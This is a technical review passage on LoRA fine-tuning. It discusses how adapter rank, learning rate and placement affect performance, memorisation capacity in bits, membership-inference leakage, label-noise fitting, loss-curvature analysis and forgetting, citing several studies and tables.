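|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA does much better than plain LoRA at the first learning rate and much worse at the last, so a paper that tested only one of those rates would report a large difference. The two are almost equal when each uses its best rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* found a similar pattern for several other variants, whose advantage at low learning rates faded as plain LoRA approached its best performance.

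Batch size can produce the same kind of contradiction. PiSSA starts from the original matrix's strongest singular directions and MiLoRA from its weakest, yet the papers that introduced them both reported gains over plain LoRA on what seemed to be the same tests. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA did better than MiLoRA at large batch sizes and worse at small ones, which is consistent with the batch sizes used in the original papers. They also found that plain LoRA beat both when it was trained at its own best batch size.

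The placement of the adapters also matters. Thinking Machines found that rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices alone, although both had about the same number of trained weights. A test that raises the rank only in attention can therefore miss an improvement available elsewhere in the model.

Rank still matters in better-controlled tests. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each rank from 4 to 256, the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B on mathematics and code tended to rise with rank for plain LoRA and the four variants they tested. O'Neill and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about rank 64 on their much smaller datasets, where using rank 32 instead raised the loss by at most 0.003.

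The shape of the learning curves helps distinguish a rank limit from a badly chosen learning rate. For each rank, Thinking Machines plotted the lowest loss reached by any learning rate at each step. Low-rank adapters kept up with high-rank ones at first and then fell behind, later at higher ranks. An unsuitable learning rate would more likely slow training from the start. Baseten (2025), the company where O'Neill and colleagues work, saw a similar pattern as datasets grew when it trained models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, the largest dataset tested, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind at that size.

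## How much information an adapter of a given rank can store

A low-rank adapter that falls behind as its dataset grows may have run out of room. To check this, researchers measure storage in bits, which work equally well for clinical notes, code and telephone numbers. Even a rank-one adapter on a large model can probably hold millions of bits, so an adapter that fails to recall a few thousand tokens of text probably fails for another reason, such as how long or in what way it was trained.

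### Counting bits with random text

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model assigns probability p to a token, arithmetic coding can record that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/2048 takes 11. The total for a sequence is its codelength. Training shortens the codelength of the training text, but with ordinary text the reduction comes from both memorisation and general learning that also helps on similar text.

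Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out general learning by training on random tokens. They drew each token independently from 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so each carries exactly 11 bits and a sequence of 64 carries 704. One sequence doesn't help predict another, so a model can't encode such sequences in fewer than 704 bits on average unless it holds information about them. If training reduces a sequence's codelength to 100 bits, the model has stored 604 bits about it.

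Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets until the amount of information stored stopped growing, and took the largest amount as the model's capacity. A small dataset doesn't reveal the limit, because the model can store all of it. The models used the GPT-2 design, had about 100,000 to 20 million weights, and were each trained from scratch for a million steps. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

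These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most, and training can end before the model has stored all it can. One model stored about 80% as much on a dataset of 4 million sequences as it did on smaller datasets, and about 55% as much on 8 million. Morris and colleagues expected both totals to keep rising with more training.

Capacity per parameter also varies with the type of model and data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how many random labels its own small transformers could memorise and found a capacity of only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

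### Capacity at different ranks

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters. Their main base model had 2.2 million weights in four layers and was pretrained on Wikipedia text. They trained each adapter for up to 256,000 steps of 512 random sequences each. The main rank-16 runs used a dataset of 4,096 sequences, so the adapter saw each one up to about 32,000 times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually goes through its data only a few times.

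The table gives the bits stored per parameter after three lengths of training. The last column is the final figure multiplied by the number of trained weights.

| What they trained | Trained weights | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
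| Rank 5, MLP only | 38,400 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 36,864 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

The result for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit weights, which suggests the two measurements are comparable. Tan and colleagues also tested each adapter on 1,024 random sequences it had not been trained on. The average saving was below 0.25 bits per sequence, so the stored bits were about the training data.

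After 128,000 steps, using a larger dataset made little difference to how much was stored. The rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits of a dataset containing 1.4 million bits, and 653,000 bits of one containing 5.8 million. The last doubling of training still raised the totals by 2 to 4% in most cases, and by 6 to 7% for the rank-1 and attention-only adapters, so the gap between rank 1 and rank 16 might narrow somewhat in longer runs.

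Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the number of trained weights by 16 and the stored bits by nearly 23. Tan and colleagues summarise this as total storage growing about as r to the power 1.13, so each weight stores more at higher rank. Redundant weights can't explain this, because their share increases with rank (to about 2% at rank 16), which would reduce the storage per weight.

The exponent of 1.13 probably doesn't hold at much higher ranks. The table's figures give about 1.20 between ranks 1 and 3 but only 1.08 between ranks 3 and 16. If the exponent stayed at 1.13, adapters above about rank 50 would store more per parameter than the whole model, which seems unlikely.

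### Where the adapter goes and what it modifies

Rank alone doesn't determine capacity. The rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices stored over a third less than the rank-5 adapter on the MLP matrices, although the two had almost the same number of trained weights. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal representation at the position where it makes a prediction. An attention adapter can only change how the model weighs and combines information from the text so far.

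The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model. After 16,000 steps, an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while an attention adapter of similar size stored 0.53. Tripling the learning rate hardly affected the MLP adapter, but the attention adapter then stored nothing measurable. Since the attention adapter was so sensitive to the learning rate, better settings for it might reduce the gap.

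Tan and colleagues also tested whether the amount an adapter can store depends on its base model being pretrained. They attached the same rank-16 adapter to the Wikipedia model and to a copy with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter had stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained model and 0.71 on the random one.

The cause turned out to be the scale of the random model's output. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. In the random model, the highest logit any token could reach was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The highest possible probability was then

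e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2047) ≈ 2.1%

A token with that probability takes about 5.5 bits to encode, so the adapter could save at most half of each token's 11 bits. Tan and colleagues then added one trainable number that multiplies all the logits. Storage on the random model rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition.

Pretraining therefore gave the adapter no extra room for random data. It may have hindered storage slightly, because the pretrained model initially assigns most of its probability to ordinary text. The model needs 1,165 bits on average to encode a random sequence, 461 more than the 704-bit baseline, and the adapter has to remove that excess before any storage counts. These comparisons of base models were single runs.

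Other experiments found a lower capacity in random models, but they trained different weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the token embeddings of a small random network and froze the rest. The network stored 0.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.9 when all the weights were trained.

*Memorization for Good* (2023) trained all of GPT-2's weights within a random subspace, much as the experiments on intrinsic dimension did. With 1,000 trainable parameters, the pretrained model could memorise random data, while a randomly initialised one could not do so efficiently. Updates in such a subspace usually have close to full rank, but 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 32,000 bits, about as much as the rank-one adapter in the table.

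### Ten megabytes in one adapter

People often publish an adapter without the data behind it, and its capacity limits how much of that data it could reveal. To estimate the limit for a typical case, Tan and colleagues consider a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a model with 7 billion weights. For Llama-2-7B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4096 × 4096 and three MLP matrices that connect 4,096 numbers with 11,008. Their widths and heights add up to 4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104 = 78,080.
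2. At rank 16, over 32 layers, the adapter has 78,080 × 16 × 32, or about 40 million weights.
3. At 2 bits per weight, it can hold 80 million bits, which is 10 megabytes.

The adapter's own file takes up about 80 megabytes with 16-bit weights, so the stored data would fill an eighth of it.

The figure of 2 bits comes from rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5. On the 0.5-billion-weight model, the adapter stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, it stored 2.00 after 16,000 steps. These runs used batches of 64 sequences, much smaller than the batches used on the 2.2-million-weight model, and storage was still rising when they ended. Tan and colleagues therefore regard 10 megabytes as a lower bound. That figure is also an extrapolation, because they tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights.

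In similar runs, rank-one adapters on three older Pythia models stored far less, at 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter. On datasets several times too large for the adapter, the measured amount was sometimes zero, because the method counts only savings below 704 bits per sequence. In one case with a result of zero, the adapter had learned that the tokens were random but not which tokens came next. It cut unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but brought no training sequence below 704.

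Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily use all of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues found that SFT stored more about its training examples than GRPO did. We also can't infer from an adapter's capacity how much information an outsider could extract.

### Recall of text and facts

Other studies ask whether the model can reproduce what it learned. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to memorise two kinds of material. One was a long text in which they replaced between none and all of the tokens with random ones. The other was a phone book of names and numbers. They varied the rank r and the length ℓ of the text, and fitted the formula

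reduction in loss = C·r^a·ℓ^(−b) + c

where the loss is an average per token and C, a, b and c are constants fitted to each model and dataset. (The paper writes α and β for the exponents.) The formula explained over 98% of the variation in every setting, including one fit that pooled all the mixtures of real and random text. Xu and colleagues call it the Parametric Memory Law.

The law describes how the loss changes without assuming that an adapter can store a fixed number of bits. If it could, and always filled up, doubling the length of the text would halve the saving per token, so b would be 1 and c would be 0 in the formula. The law allows other values. It can't hold at every rank, because the loss can't fall below zero. Xu and colleagues left out runs whose final loss was 0.69 or less.

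That cut-off corresponds to a probability of one half, since −ln 0.5 is 0.69. A token with a probability above one half is always the model's first choice. But a low average loss doesn't guarantee that every token passes the cut-off. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of a text a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.1, with a wrong token at 0.9 in that position. The average loss is only 0.03, yet the model writes the wrong token, and everything after it may be wrong too.

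Xu and colleagues found that such failures often occurred at the same few positions, even at higher ranks, so they tried training that ignores every token whose predicted probability is already above one half. The table shows the percentage of correct tokens for the random text and the percentage of perfectly recalled numbers for the phone book.

| Rank | Random text, Qwen, ordinary training | Random text, Qwen, new training | Phone book, Qwen, ordinary training | Phone book, Llama, ordinary training |
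|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
| 16 | 33.1 | 47.5 | 84.8 | 37.8 |
| 64 | 40.2 | 91.1 | 100 | 59.3 |
| 256 | 47.7 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

Recall rose with rank, but at rank 64 the change in training more than doubled recall of the random text. The rank-64 adapter clearly had unused capacity under ordinary training.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ranks from 2 to 1024 on similar 8-billion-weight models. It used 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of phone-book entries or of false claims that contradict the model's existing knowledge, such as Paris being in Italy. At each rank, recall fell as the amount of material increased, and it fell sooner at lower ranks.

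These adapters seem to have failed long before they were full. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 20,000 tokens carry at most 340,000. If a rank-2 adapter covers all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 5.2 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can store over 10 million bits, about 30 times what the task requires. The 2-bit figure comes from smaller models and much longer training, but it would have to be about 30 times too high for these adapters to have been full.

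Back and colleagues also divided the largest amount of text an adapter could recall well by its number of trained weights. This ratio peaked at low rank and then declined, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight increased up to rank 16. The two results can both be right, because Tan and colleagues gave every adapter more data than it could hold, while Back and colleagues stopped at 20,000 tokens. Once an adapter can recall all 20,000, raising its rank can only lower the ratio.

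In another test, Back and colleagues split a phone book of 64,000 tokens among several small adapters, which together had as many weights as one large adapter. The small adapters recalled it much better than the large one, provided the right adapter was always active for each question. Part of the advantage comes from choosing the right adapter, which already narrows down where the answer is. In a test on research papers with a more realistic way of choosing adapters, errors in the choice could make the system worse than a single adapter.

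A third study, *GRAFT* (2026), attributes LoRA's poor results on a more practical task to limited storage. Da Silva, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to find related research papers by writing short identifiers, each made from the opening words of a statement about a paper. The collection contained 11,359 papers with 184,288 identifiers. The score is the share of related papers that appear in the top 20 results.

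| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.169 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.217 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.237 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.322 |

The researchers conclude that the task depends on memorisation and that adapters don't have enough capacity for it. The claim about capacity is doubtful at rank 256. The identifiers have at most 12 tokens each, so storing them all takes no more than 38 million bits. Linking them to fewer than 300,000 training examples adds about 5 million bits. A rank-256 adapter on all the linear layers has about 180 million weights, which can store about 360 million bits.

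The training settings could explain at least part of the gap. Da Silva and colleagues went through the data only twice and used the same LoRA learning rate for every rank, four times the rate for full fine-tuning. Other studies found that LoRA worked best with a learning rate at least ten times that of full fine-tuning. The test also used papers that had not served as queries in training, so the score depends on generalisation as well as storage.

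### Slower learning without a floor

Thinking Machines ran supervised fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512, and the results show how a shortage of capacity might appear in more typical training. Each run went through its dataset once, so training for more steps also meant training on more data.

With full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same amount. With low-rank adapters, the loss began to fall more slowly than this trend. The company interprets this as learning slowing down when the adapter runs out of capacity.

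The loss of these adapters kept falling, but they needed more data than high-rank adapters for the same improvement. Suppose that each doubling of the data lowers the loss by 0.02 at high rank, but by only 0.01 for a low-rank adapter that has left the line. To lower the loss by another 0.02, the high-rank adapter needs twice as much data and the low-rank one needs four times as much.

An adapter that has reached its capacity can keep improving on ordinary text because the examples have much in common. It can replace details of single examples with patterns that help with many. Random sequences share no patterns, so storing more about one means storing less about another. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models from scratch on web pages. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model held less information about individual examples and predicted new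 text better. They did not test adapters, so this is only a likely explanation for the sweeps.

Every rank must have a lowest achievable loss, because the rank limits which updates are possible and therefore how well they can fit the data. The adapters in the sweeps were still improving when training ended, so they had not reached that loss.

Thinking Machines also suggests a rough way to judge whether a dataset will fit in an adapter. The total loss over the first pass through the data, in bits, is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the dataset. For language models this is typically about 1 bit per token, far below the 11 bits per random token in the capacity tests, because the model can already predict much of the text.

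By this estimate, the 73 million tokens of programming exercises that Biderman and colleagues used would just fit in the 80 million bits of the rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model. Their 20 billion tokens of Python code would need 250 times that capacity. This agrees with Thinking Machines' view that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on datasets of typical fine-tuning size but falls behind on datasets as large as those used in pretraining. The estimate is crude, because learning a general skill takes less space than memorising every example. Thinking Machines says it can't yet accurately predict when an adapter of a given rank will start to fall behind.

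## Whether rank reveals memorisation

The rank of a fine-tuning update is a poor guide to whether memorisation took place. Storing arbitrary data takes capacity, and an adapter's capacity grows with its rank, so higher ranks allow more memorisation, as experiments confirm. But capacity is only an upper limit. It doesn't show how much an update actually stores, just as the size of a hard drive doesn't show how many files are on it.

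### Counterexamples in both directions

Tan and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B to memorise 800 random sequences. The sequences carry 563,200 bits, and the adapter stored 98% of them. An update can therefore memorise almost its entire training set even at the lowest nonzero rank.

The opposite case is an update made by adding independent random noise to every weight matrix of a model. This update has full algebraic rank and a high 90% rank, but it contains no information about any training data because the noise was generated without using any. Updates from real training are less clear-cut, since their noise comes partly from the order of the examples and so depends on the data.

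Memorisation can also vary while the rank limit stays the same. Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters to find a person's ID number in a record included in the prompt. They also planted secrets, such as eight-digit identifiers, that appeared only in the training targets. Each identifier carried 26.4 bits. Supervised fine-tuning stored an average of 4.5 bits of each identifier that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of each that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of each that appeared 16 times. Rank-4 adapters trained with GRPO learned the reading task equally well and stored none of the secrets.

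If a dataset carries more bits than an update can hold, the update can't have stored all of it. The size of the adapter's file sets a strict limit. The rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 weights, so at 16 bits per weight it can hold at most 8.8 million bits, which is too few to store all of 15,000 random sequences carrying 10.6 million bits. At the measured capacity of roughly 2.5 bits per weight, the practical limit would be about 2,000 sequences, though the adapter might store more with better training.

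This inference applies only to the dataset as a whole, so any particular record could still be memorised. An adapter with room for 10 megabytes can't hold a gigabyte of incompressible customer data, but it could hold up to three million eight-digit account numbers.

### The theorem on label noise

Randomly changed labels are useful for studying memorisation because no rule predicts them, so a model can fit them only by memorising them. By Steele's theorem, a rank-r update can't fit every assignment of labels once the examples outnumber the update's degrees of freedom. This is a version of the valid inference above. It limits what a low-rank update can fit but implies nothing about what a high-rank update has stored.

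Steele warns that for classification the bound "should be interpreted qualitatively", but also argues that an adapter too small to fit all the wrong labels will fit the correct pattern instead. Counting degrees of freedom can't establish this, because such an adapter might also fail to fit some of the correct labels.

A separate theorem in the paper addresses this, using a simplified, linear model of training. Gradients from correctly labelled examples point in similar directions and add up, while those from wrongly labelled examples point in many different directions and largely cancel. Training therefore learns the correct pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later. Steele observed this order in a rank-8 adapter trained with 30% wrong labels. The loss on correctly labelled examples fell quickly, while the loss on mislabelled examples levelled off before falling. How much an adapter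 has memorised therefore depends on both its rank and when training stops.

Steele also tested ranks from 2 to 64 by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. Without wrong labels, every rank reached over 99% accuracy on the training data. When more labels were wrong, ranks 2 and 4 did not reach 100%, while ranks 32 and 64 could approach it even with 40% of the labels wrong. This is direct evidence that a higher rank leaves more room for memorisation. But the rank-64 adapter also fitted the clean data, so the rank alone wouldn't show whether an adapter had memorised wrong labels.

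The results don't follow the bound closely. Steele adapted the query and value matrices, which in DistilBERT measure 768 × 768, so a rank-32 update to one of them has 48,128 degrees of freedom. The dataset, AG News, has 120,000 training articles. If Steele used them all, there were about two and a half times as many labels as the bound, and the rank-32 adapter fitted nearly all of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers an update to one matrix and the adapter changed twelve.

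Steele then used rank to find the wrong labels, by training a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and flagging the examples that the rank-16 adapter fit much better. With 30% of the labels wrong, this method found 91.1% of the wrong labels in AG News, and 91.1% of the examples it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it found 59.5% of the wrong labels, and 71.5% of the examples it flagged were wrong.

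Capacity probably doesn't explain this success. Steele's explanation requires the rank-4 adapter to have too little room for the wrong labels and the rank-16 adapter to have enough. The full dataset would contain about 36,000 wrong labels. The adapters have 6,128 and 24,320 degrees of freedom in a single matrix, which are both too few, and 73,536 and 291,840 over all twelve matrices, which are both enough. The rank-16 adapter may instead have started to memorise sooner. The method also uses the loss on each example, which is informative at any rank, and Steele didn't test whether the loss from a single adapter would have worked as well.

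### Leakage at different ranks

A membership inference attack estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, used one to measure memorisation in Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on about 3,000 short reports of harmful drug reactions. The attack compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models assign to a report. A large increase after fine-tuning suggests that the report was in the training data.

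Savine tested the attack on training reports and on held-out reports from the same source. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen training report as more like training data than a randomly chosen held-out one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The margins of error are 0.01 to 0.02.

| Adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
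| Key | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Query and key | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Output | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Memorisation rose with rank, but it depended more on which matrices were adapted. Going from rank 1 to rank 4 raised the AUC by 0.03 or 0.04, while moving a rank-1 adapter from the query matrices to the value matrices raised it by 0.12. This may be because the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them.

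With adapters on all four kinds of attention matrix, the AUC stopped rising at about rank 50. Savine rejected the explanation that the adapter had become large enough for all the data, because its 52 million weights were far fewer than the 558 million numbers needed to represent every token as a list of internal values. He favoured the explanation that adaptation has a low intrinsic rank.

But that comparison greatly overstates how much there was to memorise. The training set had about 110,000 tokens, and a token from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so the set carried at most 1.7 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the rank-50 adapter could store about 105 million bits, over 60 times as much. Attention adapters may store less per weight, but the margin is wide. The adapter could well have had room for the whole set at ranks far below 50, so the plateau isn't evidence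 of a low intrinsic rank.

Savine also put several copies of one report into the training data and prompted the model with the report's first half. With 16 copies and a rank-one adapter on the output matrices alone, the model reproduced the second half word for word when it nearly always chose its most likely next token. With more random sampling, the longest matching passage was about a fifth as long as the second half. An attacker who used only the more random setting would have underestimated what the adapter had stored.

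Recall also rose with rank in experiments by Xu and colleagues, though changing the training method sometimes had a larger effect. Settings such as the learning rate and the length of training can have large effects too. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions. At a very low learning rate, the model trained with LoRA solved fewer than 70% of its training problems after ten passes. It memorised the solutions sooner at higher rates, and training at a moderate rate for 20 passes had a similar effect.

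One comparison used two saved versions of the same LoRA run, from the third and tenth passes through the training data, so both had the same rank limit. Both solved about 76% of a set of test problems. But the later version's perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high, which suggests that it had overfitted to the particular solutions in its training data. The later version's average accuracy on other mathematics tests was 58.1%, compared with 60.2% for the earlier one.

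Perplexity was also higher when Ruan and colleagues put adapters on more matrices, and higher still with full fine-tuning. They attribute this to the number of trained weights. That may be right, but full fine-tuning also needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA. If both used the same rate, full fine-tuning would be further along in training and might have memorised more for that reason.

### Networks trained on random labels

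The best evidence for a link between rank and memorisation comes from networks trained from scratch. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports training three kinds of network on true labels and on random ones. A network has to memorise random labels, whereas it can learn true ones from what the members of a class have in common. The simplest network, an MLP, reached zero training error in both cases, so its training accuracy can't be used to tell which labels it had learned.

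The inner layers had low effective rank with true labels and much higher effective rank with random labels. Results were similar for an image network and a sequence network, although the sequence network didn't fit the random labels perfectly. The paper suggests that true classes share a structure that also appears in the weights. This supports the intuition that unrelated details each need their own direction.

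The same test may not work on a fine-tuned model. These experiments measured whole weight matrices, W′. A pretrained matrix already has high rank, and fine-tuning usually changes it too little to alter its spectrum much. The test would therefore have to use ΔW, but in full fine-tuning, weak noise can give ΔW a high effective rank.

The experiments also compared two extremes, entirely true and entirely random labels, on the same inputs. A single fine-tuned model has no such comparison. Its update might have high rank because the model memorised details or because the task is varied, as it is when training on billions of tokens of code. Without a second update of similar size, trained on the same data with scrambled labels, there is no obvious threshold above which a rank counts as high.

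*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) comes closer to testing fine-tuning. It reports training BERT with 10% to 60% of the labels replaced at random and a penalty on the nuclear norm of ΔW, the sum of its singular values. This penalty favours updates with few directions. For example, two updates with singular values 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same Frobenius norm, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 4. The comparison runs used a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, which is the same for both updates.

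The nuclear-norm penalty gave higher average accuracy on every dataset and at every noise level, by up to 4.59 percentage points. On handwritten digits, where the network trained from scratch, the advantage reached 17.78 points and came with less memorisation of the wrong labels. The paper's suggested explanation is that a lower effective rank limits memorisation. But the nuclear norm also penalises the size of the update, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Even if lowering the rank reduces memorisation, a high rank could have other causes.

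### Reward overfitting in reinforcement learning

If a few strong directions held the general skill and the many weak ones held details of the training data, splitting the update could separate the two. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) report evidence for something like this in reinforcement learning in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target number, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics.

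Ye and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a modified version that, every ten steps, calculated the update relative to the original model, kept only its strongest singular component and continued from there. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher rewards on the training questions, but its accuracy on test questions was only slightly higher. They conclude that the discarded components mostly raised the training reward without improving the general skill, and call this implicit reward overfitting.

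The gap between reward and accuracy doesn't establish memorisation. In this kind of training, the model earns its reward on each question before learning from it. If training goes through the questions only once, a higher reward can't come from having memorised them. The model might instead have adapted to the general style of the training questions, or the reward and the test might measure slightly different things. A better test would score the final model in the same way on questions it had trained on and on similar new ones.

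The discarded directions also affected performance on tests other than the training reward. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues reduced the updates of published RL models to their strongest component once, after training. Like Cai and colleagues, they scaled this component up to the norm of the full update. The table shows one model's results on tests of safety, general knowledge and instruction following. The first row is presumably the model before RL.

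| Model | Safety | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.3 | 74.6 | 78.7 |
| After RL | 77.4 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| Strongest component only, enlarged | 73.2 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

Most of the other models also did worse after the cut. The main exception, a Llama model that improved on three of its four tests, had been trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions maintain the model's general abilities. But the model in the first row has no RL update and scores highest, so those abilities must come from the original weights. The weaker directions may have offset some harm from the strongest one, or enlarging the strongest one may have caused the harm. Neither explanation fits the idea that the weaker directions only store training examples.

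### Loss curvature as an alternative

Singular values depend only on the matrix, whereas memorisation also depends on how the model uses the matrix on particular data. Loss curvature also depends on the data. It is high along a direction in the weights if the slope of the loss steepens quickly as the weights move that way.

Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorised examples. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose that 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and that one of them, which is memorised, also has a curvature of 50 along a private direction. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction but only 50/1,000, or 0.05, along the private one, because the other 999 examples have no curvature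 there. Across a whole dataset, memorisation therefore tends to lie in the flat directions.

To estimate average curvature in the language model OLMo-2 7B, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through it. For each MLP matrix, they recorded the inputs x and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the outputs. They calculated the averages of xxᵀ and ggᵀ and found the eigenvectors of each, which are its main directions of variation. An input eigenvector v and an output eigenvector u give a rank-one piece uvᵀ, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates its curvature. The product is large when inputs often lie along v and the loss is sensitive to the output along u.

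They compared passages that the model could recite from its training data with ordinary text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Across the groups in between, the balance shifted towards ordinary text as curvature increased.

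Singular vectors separated memorised passages from other text less consistently than curvature did. The separation was clear in the last layer and in one matrix around layer 20, but it lacked the steady order seen with curvature. In the last layer, the strongest tenth of the singular directions responded more to the memorised passages, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strong directions held general skills and weak ones held memorised details. In an image model trained with 10% random labels, curvature again separated memorised examples from the rest, but singular vectors did not.

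Removing the low-curvature pieces stopped much of the recitation, including passages that the researchers hadn't targeted. It also consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, but not general logical reasoning. Low curvature is therefore a sign of specialised directions that few inputs use, and these directions support arithmetic and factual recall as well as verbatim memorisation.

Merullo and colleagues studied whole weight matrices, so their method would still need testing on fine-tuning updates. One could measure how much of ΔW falls on low-curvature pieces. This can't be determined from rank, because two rank-one updates of the same size have identical singular values even if one lies along a widely shared direction and the other along a direction that only one training example uses.

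*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used a different kind of curvature, which measures how the loss bends as the input changes, in models that generate images. The curvature on training images diverged from the curvature on held-out images when the model began to memorise, but it didn't show how often the model copied any particular image. For that question, the paper defines memorisation as the change in the loss on an image when that image is left out of the training set. This measures the image's effect directly, but requires retraining the model without the image.

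## How low-rank updates cause or limit forgetting

LoRA's reputation for preserving what a model has already learned comes largely from 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues, in which models tuned with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones but usually also learned less. Later work traced part of the forgetting under LoRA to a few strong new directions in the tuned matrices. Rank affects how strong those directions become, but so do the learning rate, the scale factor α and the length of training.

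### Less learning and less forgetting

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning for each. They tested the new skill on 164 programming problems or 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The retained score is the model's average on three tests of common sense and school science. The table shows all scores as percentages, measured after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining or four passes through the instruction data.

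| Training | Score | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | New skill | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| | Retained | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | New skill | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| | Retained | 63.7 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Code, instructions | New skill | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| | Retained | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
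| Maths, instructions | New skill | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| | Retained | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 59.0 |

In every setting, LoRA adapters of higher rank learned more and forgot more. Full fine-tuning forgot far more than any adapter on code, but on mathematics it forgot only slightly more than the rank-256 adapter, or no more. Some adapters had hardly learned anything. For example, training the rank-16 adapter on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages raised the share of mathematics problems solved by little more than one percentage point, from 14.5%.

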